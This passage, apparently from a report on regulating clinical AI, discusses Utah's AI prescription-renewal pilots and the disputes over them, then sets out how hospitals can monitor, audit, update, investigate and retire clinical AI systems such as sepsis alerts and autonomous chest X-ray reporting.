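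The lack of serious reported harm is also only partly reassuring. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the software, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. But physicians were approving every renewal during this period, so few of the software's errors could have reached a patient. Doctronic also has to report only the injuries it becomes aware of, and a hospital that treats a bleeding patient may not know that an AI system renewed the blood thinner.

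### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, argued that every renewal is a clinical decision because the prescriber has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether new side effects or interactions have appeared and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without this assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

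The complaint about consultation is well founded. The board dated the agreement to 6 January 2026, the day it was publicly announced (Deseret News, 2026), but the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, presented the pilot as an opportunity for the medical board to learn and promised to share its benchmark results with the board.

The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that physicians were approving every renewal, and that the Office could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. It also objected that the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter had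 acted outside a public meeting. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

The state's main argument is sound for phase one. A patient whose renewal needs a physician's approval is probably about as safe as one who uses a busy clinic, and suspending the pilot would have ended the collection of data. But the argument depends on that approval, which phase two removes, so it gives no reason to think the software will be safe without it. The benchmark also has no number, so the company cannot miss it. The board compared the software with a careful physician who reassesses the patient each time. Many renewals get much less attention than that, and the comparison that matters for patients is with the care they would otherwise receive.

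The American College of Physicians objected to the later phases. It opposes any system that approves renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a renewal request can be when someone notices that a disease is getting worse. This is an objection to the pilot's purpose, and no result from phase one could answer it, though phase two could at least partly answer it by showing how often a later review finds something that needed attention.

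Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a position between the two. Her commentary in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), credited the pilot with real safeguards and said it deserved analysis instead of dismissal. She had four main criticisms:

- There was little evidence of performance before launch.
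- The state had planned no independent evaluation and no publication of Doctronic's own findings.
- Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for errors.
- Patients who no longer need an appointment to renew a drug may miss preventive care, since physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring them in.

The first criticism is strong. The main evidence in Doctronic's proposal was a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Several of the company's people wrote the study. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas renewing a prescription means judging whether a treatment that began months ago is still right. A silent trial on real renewal requests would have tested the actual task.

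Mello's concern about preventive care is harder to assess. Requiring an appointment to renew blood pressure drugs leads some patients to get check-ups, but others will run out of the drug. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US and that about 30% of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting a prescription. If both figures were right, easier renewals could prevent at most about 37,500 deaths a year nationwide. The pilot has not yet shown any such benefit. After three months, the Office had only anecdotes, such as praise for the service's languages and opening hours, and had postponed most measures of benefit to later phases. To measure the effect, the state could compare how regularly Doctronic's patients and similar patients of ordinary clinics collect their drugs.

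The legal scholar Sara Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the pilot might violate federal law and that its future depends on the FDA, which has so far taken no action. If the FDA intervened, the pilot could end abruptly even if nothing had gone wrong in Utah, which is another reason to plan the fallback early.

### Changes to the records, the drugs and the terms

In its memorandum of 6 May, the Office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record. A Surescripts record does not reliably show declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The Office therefore compared three options: requiring either the full record or a free video visit with a clinician, requiring Doctronic to recommend these and document why patients declined, or leaving the rules unchanged.

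The Office chose the recommendation over the requirement. It argued that many renewals already happen with little information, since Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity without asking the prescriber. It also argued that a requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor, who might benefit most. But the memorandum concedes that the comparison with pharmacists is incomplete. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and Doctronic renews long-term prescriptions for chronic disease, where a patient's history matters most. A free video visit would be available even to people without a regular doctor, so the requirement would have excluded fewer patients than the Office feared.

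The Office also relied on the list of drugs, which it said excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its proposals a few pages later contradict this. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted current laboratory values on file, questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply limited to 30 days and a visit to a physician after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed banning automatic renewals of short steroid courses and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

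These are good limits of use because each one addresses a specific way the drug can cause harm. They came four months after the public launch, partly in response to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Consulting the boards before the launch could have put the same limits in place for the first patient.

The Office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also wanted to stop Doctronic from capping damages over a renewal at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Doctronic advertises malpractice insurance for its AI, so it should not need either clause.

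The state's slides for the medical board list the changes to the pilot: one drug removed, stronger requirements on medical records and continuity of care, revised liability terms, and outside validation of Doctronic's data. Fierce Healthcare's count of 191 drugs is consistent with removing one from the original 192. The slides also name Mello and Mark Sendak, who proposed the Model Facts label, as members of the state's new advisory group. Utah has therefore acted on several of its critics' points. The independent evaluation could be more informative than anything published so far.

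### Utah's later pilots

Legion's agreement is narrower than Doctronic's. It covers maintenance psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and excludes benzodiazepines, antipsychotics and controlled substances. The software must immediately hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. A narrow list makes the first 250 cases more informative because more of them involve the same few drugs and risks.

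In October 2026 the state went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's software to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports two further pilots, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. This time the state announced outside evaluators at the launch, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the experiment. The state mentions about 40 more proposals in its slides.

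Letting software write a first prescription is a larger step than letting it renew one, because with a renewal a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has tolerated the drug. Acne is a fairly safe condition to start with, provided the list of drugs the software can prescribe is cautious. Some acne treatments are mild creams, but isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects.

Mello had warned of this kind of growth. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she agreed that most drugs in the Doctronic pilot are low risk, but observed that approving one use of AI quickly leads to much wider use than anyone first intended. Utah approved first prescriptions before Doctronic had publicly reported any results from phase two. Nolla's physicians will still review its early cases, so the decision puts few patients at immediate risk. But the state's pilots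 had not produced any evidence that AI prescribes safely without a physician, so Utah cannot have based its decision on such evidence.

### What a staged plan must state in advance

Britain is considering a staged approach too. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, proposed staged authorisation, in which a regulator first allows a limited use and widens it as evidence accumulates. This extends the agency's existing preference for a narrow intended use that the maker expands later. The legal basis differs from Utah's. Utah suspends its licensing rules for one company at a time, under a contract that incorporates the company's own plan. Under staged authorisation, the limits would be part of the product's permission to be on the market, and the device regulator would decide when to relax them. That should make the stages more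 consistent between companies, although a national regulator may take longer than a small state office to approve each step.

Either approach depends on what the plan specifies before the first patient. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that someone must define the skills an AI system needs and measure its particular risks before deployment. The gaps in the Doctronic agreement suggest what else the plan should specify about the stages. The last column gives possible entries for a similar renewal service.

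| What to state | Doctronic agreement | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | A patient, whatever the drug | A renewal, with separate counts for blood thinners, steroids and all other drugs |
| The pass mark | None | No serious error in 3,000 ordinary renewals |
| Who reviews | Licensed physicians, in practice the company's own | Independent physicians who decide before seeing the AI's answer and can open the medical record |
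| Time limit for later review | None | One working day |
| What restarts a stage | Nothing specified | A new model, a new class of drug or a lower threshold for approval |
| What moves the release back a stage | Nothing specified, though the Office can end the pilot | One serious injury that the software probably caused |
| What patients fall back on | Nothing specified for termination | A free video visit before their supply runs out |
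| How to find harm | The company reports what it becomes aware of | The company asks every patient after 30 days about side effects and hospital visits |
| What to publish | No fixed schedule | The number of cases and errors in each group, every three months |

The state should base the pass mark on how much harm it is willing to risk. Limiting the rate of serious errors to 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without one. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take physicians 150 hours, which is feasible for a company that hopes to handle hundreds of thousands of renewals. Blood thinners need a separate count, and 300 cases without a serious error would support a limit of about 1%. A cautious state might want many more before it allows blood thinner renewals without prior review.

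The plan also has to specify what happens if the system narrowly fails. If reviewers find one serious error among the 3,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.16%, and the company would need about 4,750 cases in total, with no second error, to bring that upper limit below 0.1%. Without a maximum number of cases, the company can keep adding more until the system passes by chance. The plan should therefore allow one extension of a fixed size. If the system still fails, the company must correct the fault and begin the stage again with new patients.

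## Monitoring the system and deciding when to stop it

A clinical AI system that has passed every stage of its release can still become unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, because patients, equipment, coding systems and clinical practice change. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Hospitals should therefore monitor a new system most closely in its first year and continue monitoring it afterwards.

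### What to measure

Changes in the inputs give the earliest warning because staff can detect them before patients' outcomes are known. A hospital can count daily how many sepsis scores lacked a blood result and how many values fell outside the usual range. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI systems after their development. One study traced harmful changes in the data to new laboratory assays, a different mix of ages and admissions, and the COVID-19 pandemic. Another monitored routing failures, which can keep a scan from reaching the software. But a third found that a model kept performing well while its clinical context changed, so a change in the inputs is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm.

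Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If 100 patients each have a predicted sepsis risk of 20%, about 20 of them should develop sepsis. If only 10 do, the score may still rank patients as well as before, so its AUC stays the same, but the alert now goes off for patients at half the intended risk. A hospital that tracks only the AUC would miss this change. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which calibration worsened while the AUC stayed the same.

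Missed cases are harder to count because there is no alert to check. The hospital has to identify everyone who had sepsis, using a definition that does not depend on the alert, and find out which of them the system did not flag in time. One service in the review had consultants read cases a second time and tracked patients who came back.

As El Arab and colleagues explain, a model that works can also appear to get worse, because when early treatment prevents the predicted harm, a correct alert looks like a false alarm. If the maker then retrains the model on these patients' records, it may learn that they were never at risk. The hospital should record which alerts staff acted on, so that the maker can analyse those patients separately.

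Small groups of patients need to be counted separately because a random sample can miss them. If 3% of patients are on dialysis, a random sample of 20 cases will include none of them more than half the time. The hospital can instead review every dialysis patient's case or combine a year of results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, treats auditing groups with few confirmed outcomes as an open research question.

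Override rates can be too low as well as too high. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found rates of 12% to 38% in the four studies that reported them, but that range is not a target. If seven alerts in eight are false and staff override only a third, they are probably treating many patients unnecessarily. If they override nearly all, they may be dismissing true alerts unread. A sudden change in the rate is often more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 30% to 10% in two months and nobody has updated the software, staff may have stopped checking the alerts.

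Complaints and near misses can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a dialysis patient was a near miss, and a hospital that recorded it only as an overridden alert would have learned nothing about the protocol. A button on the override screen marked "this could have caused harm" would make such events easy to report.

### Setting a warning level and a stop level

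A warning level is a result that obliges someone to investigate, and a stop level is one that obliges them to stop using the system. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend fixing the thresholds for escalation in advance. Otherwise, staff who depend on a system can easily explain away a month of poor results. There is no standard set of levels, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* calls for researchers to clarify which measures should trigger action.

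The hypothetical hospital described earlier has 25 septic patients a week, and its score normally flags 15 of them in time. The hospital's levels might look like this.

| Measure | Usual | Warning level | Stop level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without a recent blood result, per day | 3% | 8% | 25% |
| Septic patients flagged in time, per 100 | 60 | Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 45 |
| Alerts for each patient who develops sepsis | 8 | 12 | 20 |
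| Alerts that staff override | 75% | Below 50% or above 90% | None |
| Harm | None | Any near miss | One death or serious injury that the alert probably caused |

The hospital needs four weeks to see 100 septic patients. When the score is working normally, it flags 60% of them on average, but chance alone will push the number flagged below 50 in about 2% of four-week periods and below 45 in about one period in 1,000. If a laboratory change reduces the average to 40%, the number will fall below 50 in 97% of periods and below 45 in 82%, but below 40 in fewer than half. A stop level of 45 therefore catches the fault sooner than a level of 40 and adds hardly any false alarms.

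Override rates have no stop level because they don't show whether patients are being harmed. Having few stop levels also reduces how often false warnings stop the system. If a hospital tracks seven independent measures and each gives a false warning in 5% of months, it will have at least one false warning in about 30% of months. Staff can investigate that many warnings, but a hospital that stopped the system each time would soon abandon its own rule.

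The hospital also needs to name a person who must act on these levels. The Royal College of Radiologists, in its guidance for UK imaging departments, recommends making one person responsible for monitoring AI, with regular reports to the clinical director. The hospital should also name a deputy and set deadlines. For example, the clinical owner might have three working days to investigate a warning, but have to stop the system on the day it reaches a stop level. The owner should not be allowed to wait for another month's figures, because the person who introduced a tool is often its strongest supporter. When this score is stopped, nurses screen every patient by hand, as described in the section on the fallback.

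### How many cases to audit

When software produces text, someone usually has to read a sample to find the errors. Suppose it drafts 400 discharge summaries a month and a doctor checks 5% of them, or 20, against the patients' records. The chance of finding at least one serious error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the proportion of summaries with a serious error and *n* is the number checked. This formula subtracts from 1 the chance of a clean record, which was calculated the same way for Utah's pilot.

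With an error rate of 1%, the doctor has an 18% chance of seeing an error in a given month's audit. If the rate rises to 3%, the number of faulty summaries triples from four to 12 a month, but the chance of seeing one rises only to 46%, so the doctor still finds none in more than half of months. Finding an error is also weak evidence of a problem, because it happens in nearly one month in five even when the error rate is 1%.

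With a larger sample, the hospital can wait for several errors before it acts, so it can better tell a real increase from bad luck. The last row of the table is based on the same assumption as the example of drafted messages, that the riskiest tenth (here, perhaps the summaries with many medication changes) contains 70% of the serious errors.

| Summaries audited per month | Errors that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm (true rate 1%) | Chance of catching the rise (true rate 3%) |
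|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 20 at random | 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 100 at random | 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 200 at random | 5 | 5% | 72% |
| All 400 | 8 | 5% | 91% |
| 20 from the riskiest 40 | 4 | 5% | 63% |

Auditing 20 well-chosen summaries works slightly better than auditing 100 random ones, with a fifth of the work. But to choose them well, the hospital has to know where the errors are. If an update starts to drop allergies from the simplest summaries, an auditor who reads only complicated ones will miss it. Combining a targeted sample with a small random one is safer.

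The hospital could also keep auditing 20 random summaries a month and combine five months of results. This gives the same statistical power as auditing 100 in one month, but over those five months the higher error rate would produce 40 additional faulty summaries. Utah's monthly samples of prescription renewals have a similar problem.

These figures hold only if the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only half, the chance of catching the rise with 20 random summaries falls from 46% to 26%. Planting errors can show how often auditors miss them, as it does for reviewers.

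### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

Auditing matters most when nobody checks the individual outputs. ChestLink, sold by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, can report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it rates them as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink was the first software certified in Europe for this use, as a class IIb device. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that has Oxipit as a client, describes a person regularly auditing a sample of the reports but gives no results from these audits.

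The published error figures come mostly from studies in which radiologists still read the films. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a Danish study from 2023, tested an AI system on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients. The system recognised 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal films and 99.8% of the 617 with critical findings, compared with 72% and 93.5% for the radiologists' original reports. It achieved this by classifying very few films as normal, including only 120 of the 429 that were. A hospital could therefore have spared its radiologists from reading about 8% of all films.

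*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger silent trial of another product, on 63,083 films at five NHS hospital sites. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all films. But only films the AI calls normal could go without a radiologist's reading. The AI called 12,422 films normal, and the miss rate among these was 0.25%, or one in 400.

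| Study | Films the AI called normal | What counted as a miss | Misses among those films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2023 | 130 | Any abnormality | 10 (7.7%), one of them critical |
| Five NHS sites, 2026 | 12,422 | A clinically significant finding | 31 (0.25%) |
| Leiden, maker's account | 3,000–4,000 | An abnormal film | About 10 (0.3%), if half the films were abnormal |
| ChestEye, another Oxipit product | 1,089 | Any finding | 93 (8.5%) |

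The percentages are not directly comparable, because a healed rib fracture may count as a miss in one study but not in another. The last row comes from *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, which tested software meant to assist radiologists. A hospital should not assume that two products from the same company are equally safe to use alone. The NHS trial may also have missed some errors, because it looked for disagreements between the AI and the radiologists' reports. A tumour that both overlooked would not appear among the 31.

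There is a good case for autonomous reporting where radiologists are scarce. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* suggests that patients whose X-rays the AI has cleared may be at less risk than patients with an ordinary report. A later study, also led by Plesner, supports this. According to RSNA, it found that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than the current standard. Plesner still wanted a prospective test before wide use.

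The law in some countries still prevents AI from reporting X-rays autonomously. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that British radiation rules require a human to sign every report. Leiden University Medical Centre found that ChestLink could report 15–20% of the hospital's X-rays, but a physician there still validates the results. Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, attributes this to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act, although Article 14 of the Act does not require a person to approve every output.

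Once radiologists stop reading the films the AI calls normal, the hospital can no longer find errors by comparing their reports with the AI's. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of these films. They doubt that adverse event reports would be enough, since people report few incidents with medical devices.

Random selection alone would not be enough either. If the five NHS sites used the software autonomously and re-read 5% of the films it cleared, radiologists would check about 620 films a year and find one or two significant misses on average. They would find none in about one year in five. If the true miss rate doubled, they would find about three a year, too few to distinguish the increase from chance.

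The hospital therefore also needs to work backwards from diagnoses. Every month, it could list patients newly diagnosed with lung cancer and check whether the AI had cleared any of their X-rays in the previous two years. This finds the most serious misses but may take many months. Re-reading a targeted sample is faster. Nash and colleagues mention lifelong smokers with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray really is normal. Radiologists could re-read every X-ray the AI cleared for such patients, with the referral letter in front of them.

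The audited films should go into the radiologists' ordinary worklist without a label, because radiologists in German breast screening spent about half as long on images that software had labelled "normal". Mixing in these films also keeps normal X-rays in front of radiologists, who may lose their sense of what one looks like if they see only abnormal ones.

The evidence does not cover software that writes full reports. At a debate in February 2026, a researcher described a comparison of four generative models for chest X-rays. RSNA reports that 28% to 67% of their output was acceptable and that hallucination rates ranged from 5% to 55%. An auditor of such a system would have to look for invented findings as well as missed ones. At these rates, a hospital should not use it autonomously.

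### What hospitals do in practice

Little published evidence shows that hospitals monitor AI systematically. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and found only 18 eligible studies, only a few of which monitored a system in live use. Most of the 18 came from wealthy countries, and radiology was overrepresented.

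*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the deployments had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because researchers often publish before long-term monitoring begins, and a hospital may have arrangements that a paper doesn't mention. A fairer conclusion is that the people who write about these systems seldom treat oversight after launch as part of the project. The finding is also hard to check because Yesil does not name the review.

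*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust turned the safety and monitoring gaps it found while introducing fracture-detection software into a checklist for later projects. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages departments to register the AI devices they use, which could help reveal a fault that affects several hospitals.

Accreditation could make monitoring more consistent, because hospitals already prepare for regular inspections. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that includes continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of AI safety events. In Australia, the healthcare AI alliance AAAiH (2026) called for urgent funding to monitor AI in routine use and suggested independent review through existing accreditation. Inspectors should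 ask for the hospital's policy document and for evidence of its last warning, including who investigated it and what changed as a result.

### Updates and change control plans

An update can make months of monitoring data outdated. The hospital should ask for a new review if an update changes the intended use, the patients, the inputs, the underlying model or the alert threshold. A spelling correction on the screen needs only a quick check. For anything in between, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred local cases and examine every case where the results differ. It should then audit more cases than usual for the first month and restart its counts, so that good results from the old version can't hide errors in the new one.

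Makers face a similar problem with regulators. In the US, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which is slow for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission. A plan has three parts:

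- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making and testing it, including the data, the pass marks and how users will learn of it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes could affect one another.

The maker of the wrist software, for example, might plan to retrain it for new X-ray detectors. The plan could require each new version, before release to hospitals, to find at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of 1,000 and to do no worse than the old version in any age group. Detecting hip fractures as well would be a new use and need a new submission. Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the maker planned and had assessed at the outset.

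A change control plan requires the maker to test each new version before releasing it. By contrast, a model that retrains itself on data from incoming patients can change its behaviour without anyone validating the change, which is why *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises against it. Hospitals still need to test each update themselves, even if the FDA approved it in advance.

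Some companies want to replace repeated FDA review of updates to certain radiology tools with continuing oversight of the tools in use. Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?* describes a petition proposing this change, on which the FDA opened public comment in December 2025. Rad AI sells radiology software and could benefit from the change. The idea is reasonable in principle, since use on real patients provides evidence that a test set can't. But it relies on hospitals to detect bad updates, and few have shown they can.

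### Reporting and investigating incidents

Regulators set deadlines for makers to report serious incidents. In the US, a maker normally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and five working days if it must act urgently to prevent further serious harm. Under the EU's device rules, the limit is 15 days in most cases, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. These requirements are in addition to the hospital's duties, described earlier.

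These deadlines have no effect if nobody connects the injury with the software. When a sepsis alert fails to go off and the patient dies, the death looks like the result of sepsis. A hospital can make the connection more likely by adding a question to its ordinary incident form: "Did an AI system produce an output about this patient, or should it have?" Someone then has to check the logs, because the person filling in the form may not know the answer.

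The investigation should establish whether other patients are at risk. Suppose a radiologist finds that the AI cleared an X-ray with a visible tumour, and the X-ray came from a scanner installed in March. The team should re-read every X-ray from that scanner that the AI has cleared. If there are 300, re-reading them at two minutes each will take ten hours. Until the team has finished, X-rays from that scanner should go to a radiologist.

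Patients whose X-ray was reported as normal but is later found to be abnormal need to know what happened and what the hospital will do about it. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes a framework covering the whole life of a clinical AI system, including incident investigation, patient communication and ways to seek redress, and notes that the law does not yet impose all of these duties. Hospitals should adopt them anyway, since a patient who was told that an X-ray was normal may ignore symptoms for months.

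### Retiring a system

A hospital may retire a system because it has a fault nobody can correct, its maker has ended support, or it no longer helps. El Arab and colleagues found little evidence on how organisations retire models. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* warns that when a project team disbands at the end of a study, it can leave behind a model that nobody is responsible for. An annual review in which an owner has to justify keeping each system would reveal any that have no owner.

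Retirement can be more orderly than an emergency stop because there is time to prepare:

1. The clinical owner sets a date and tells staff, the maker and any patients who use the system directly.
2. The technical owner finds everything that depends on the system, such as treatment protocols, staffing plans and other software that uses its score.
3. The ward trains staff in the method that will replace it and checks that there are enough of them on every shift.
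4. The technical owner switches the system off one ward at a time and removes its results from the screens, so that nobody acts on an old score.
5. Clinicians deal with any open alerts, orders and follow-up appointments.
6. The technical owner closes the system's accounts and data feeds, and the maker returns or deletes patient data as the contract requires.
7. The hospital keeps the logs, the last version's settings and the record of past incidents.

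The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for only six months, but a patient may discover a missed cancer years later. Hospitals should keep the logs for as long as a patient could bring a claim.

The hospital should also keep measuring patients' outcomes after it switches the system off. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports that only three of the AI devices cleared by the FDA had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert one ward at a time, in random order, can compare how quickly septic patients receive antibiotics with and without it. If treatment becomes slower, the hospital has a reason to look for a better alert. If nothing changes, it can save the cost of a replacement.
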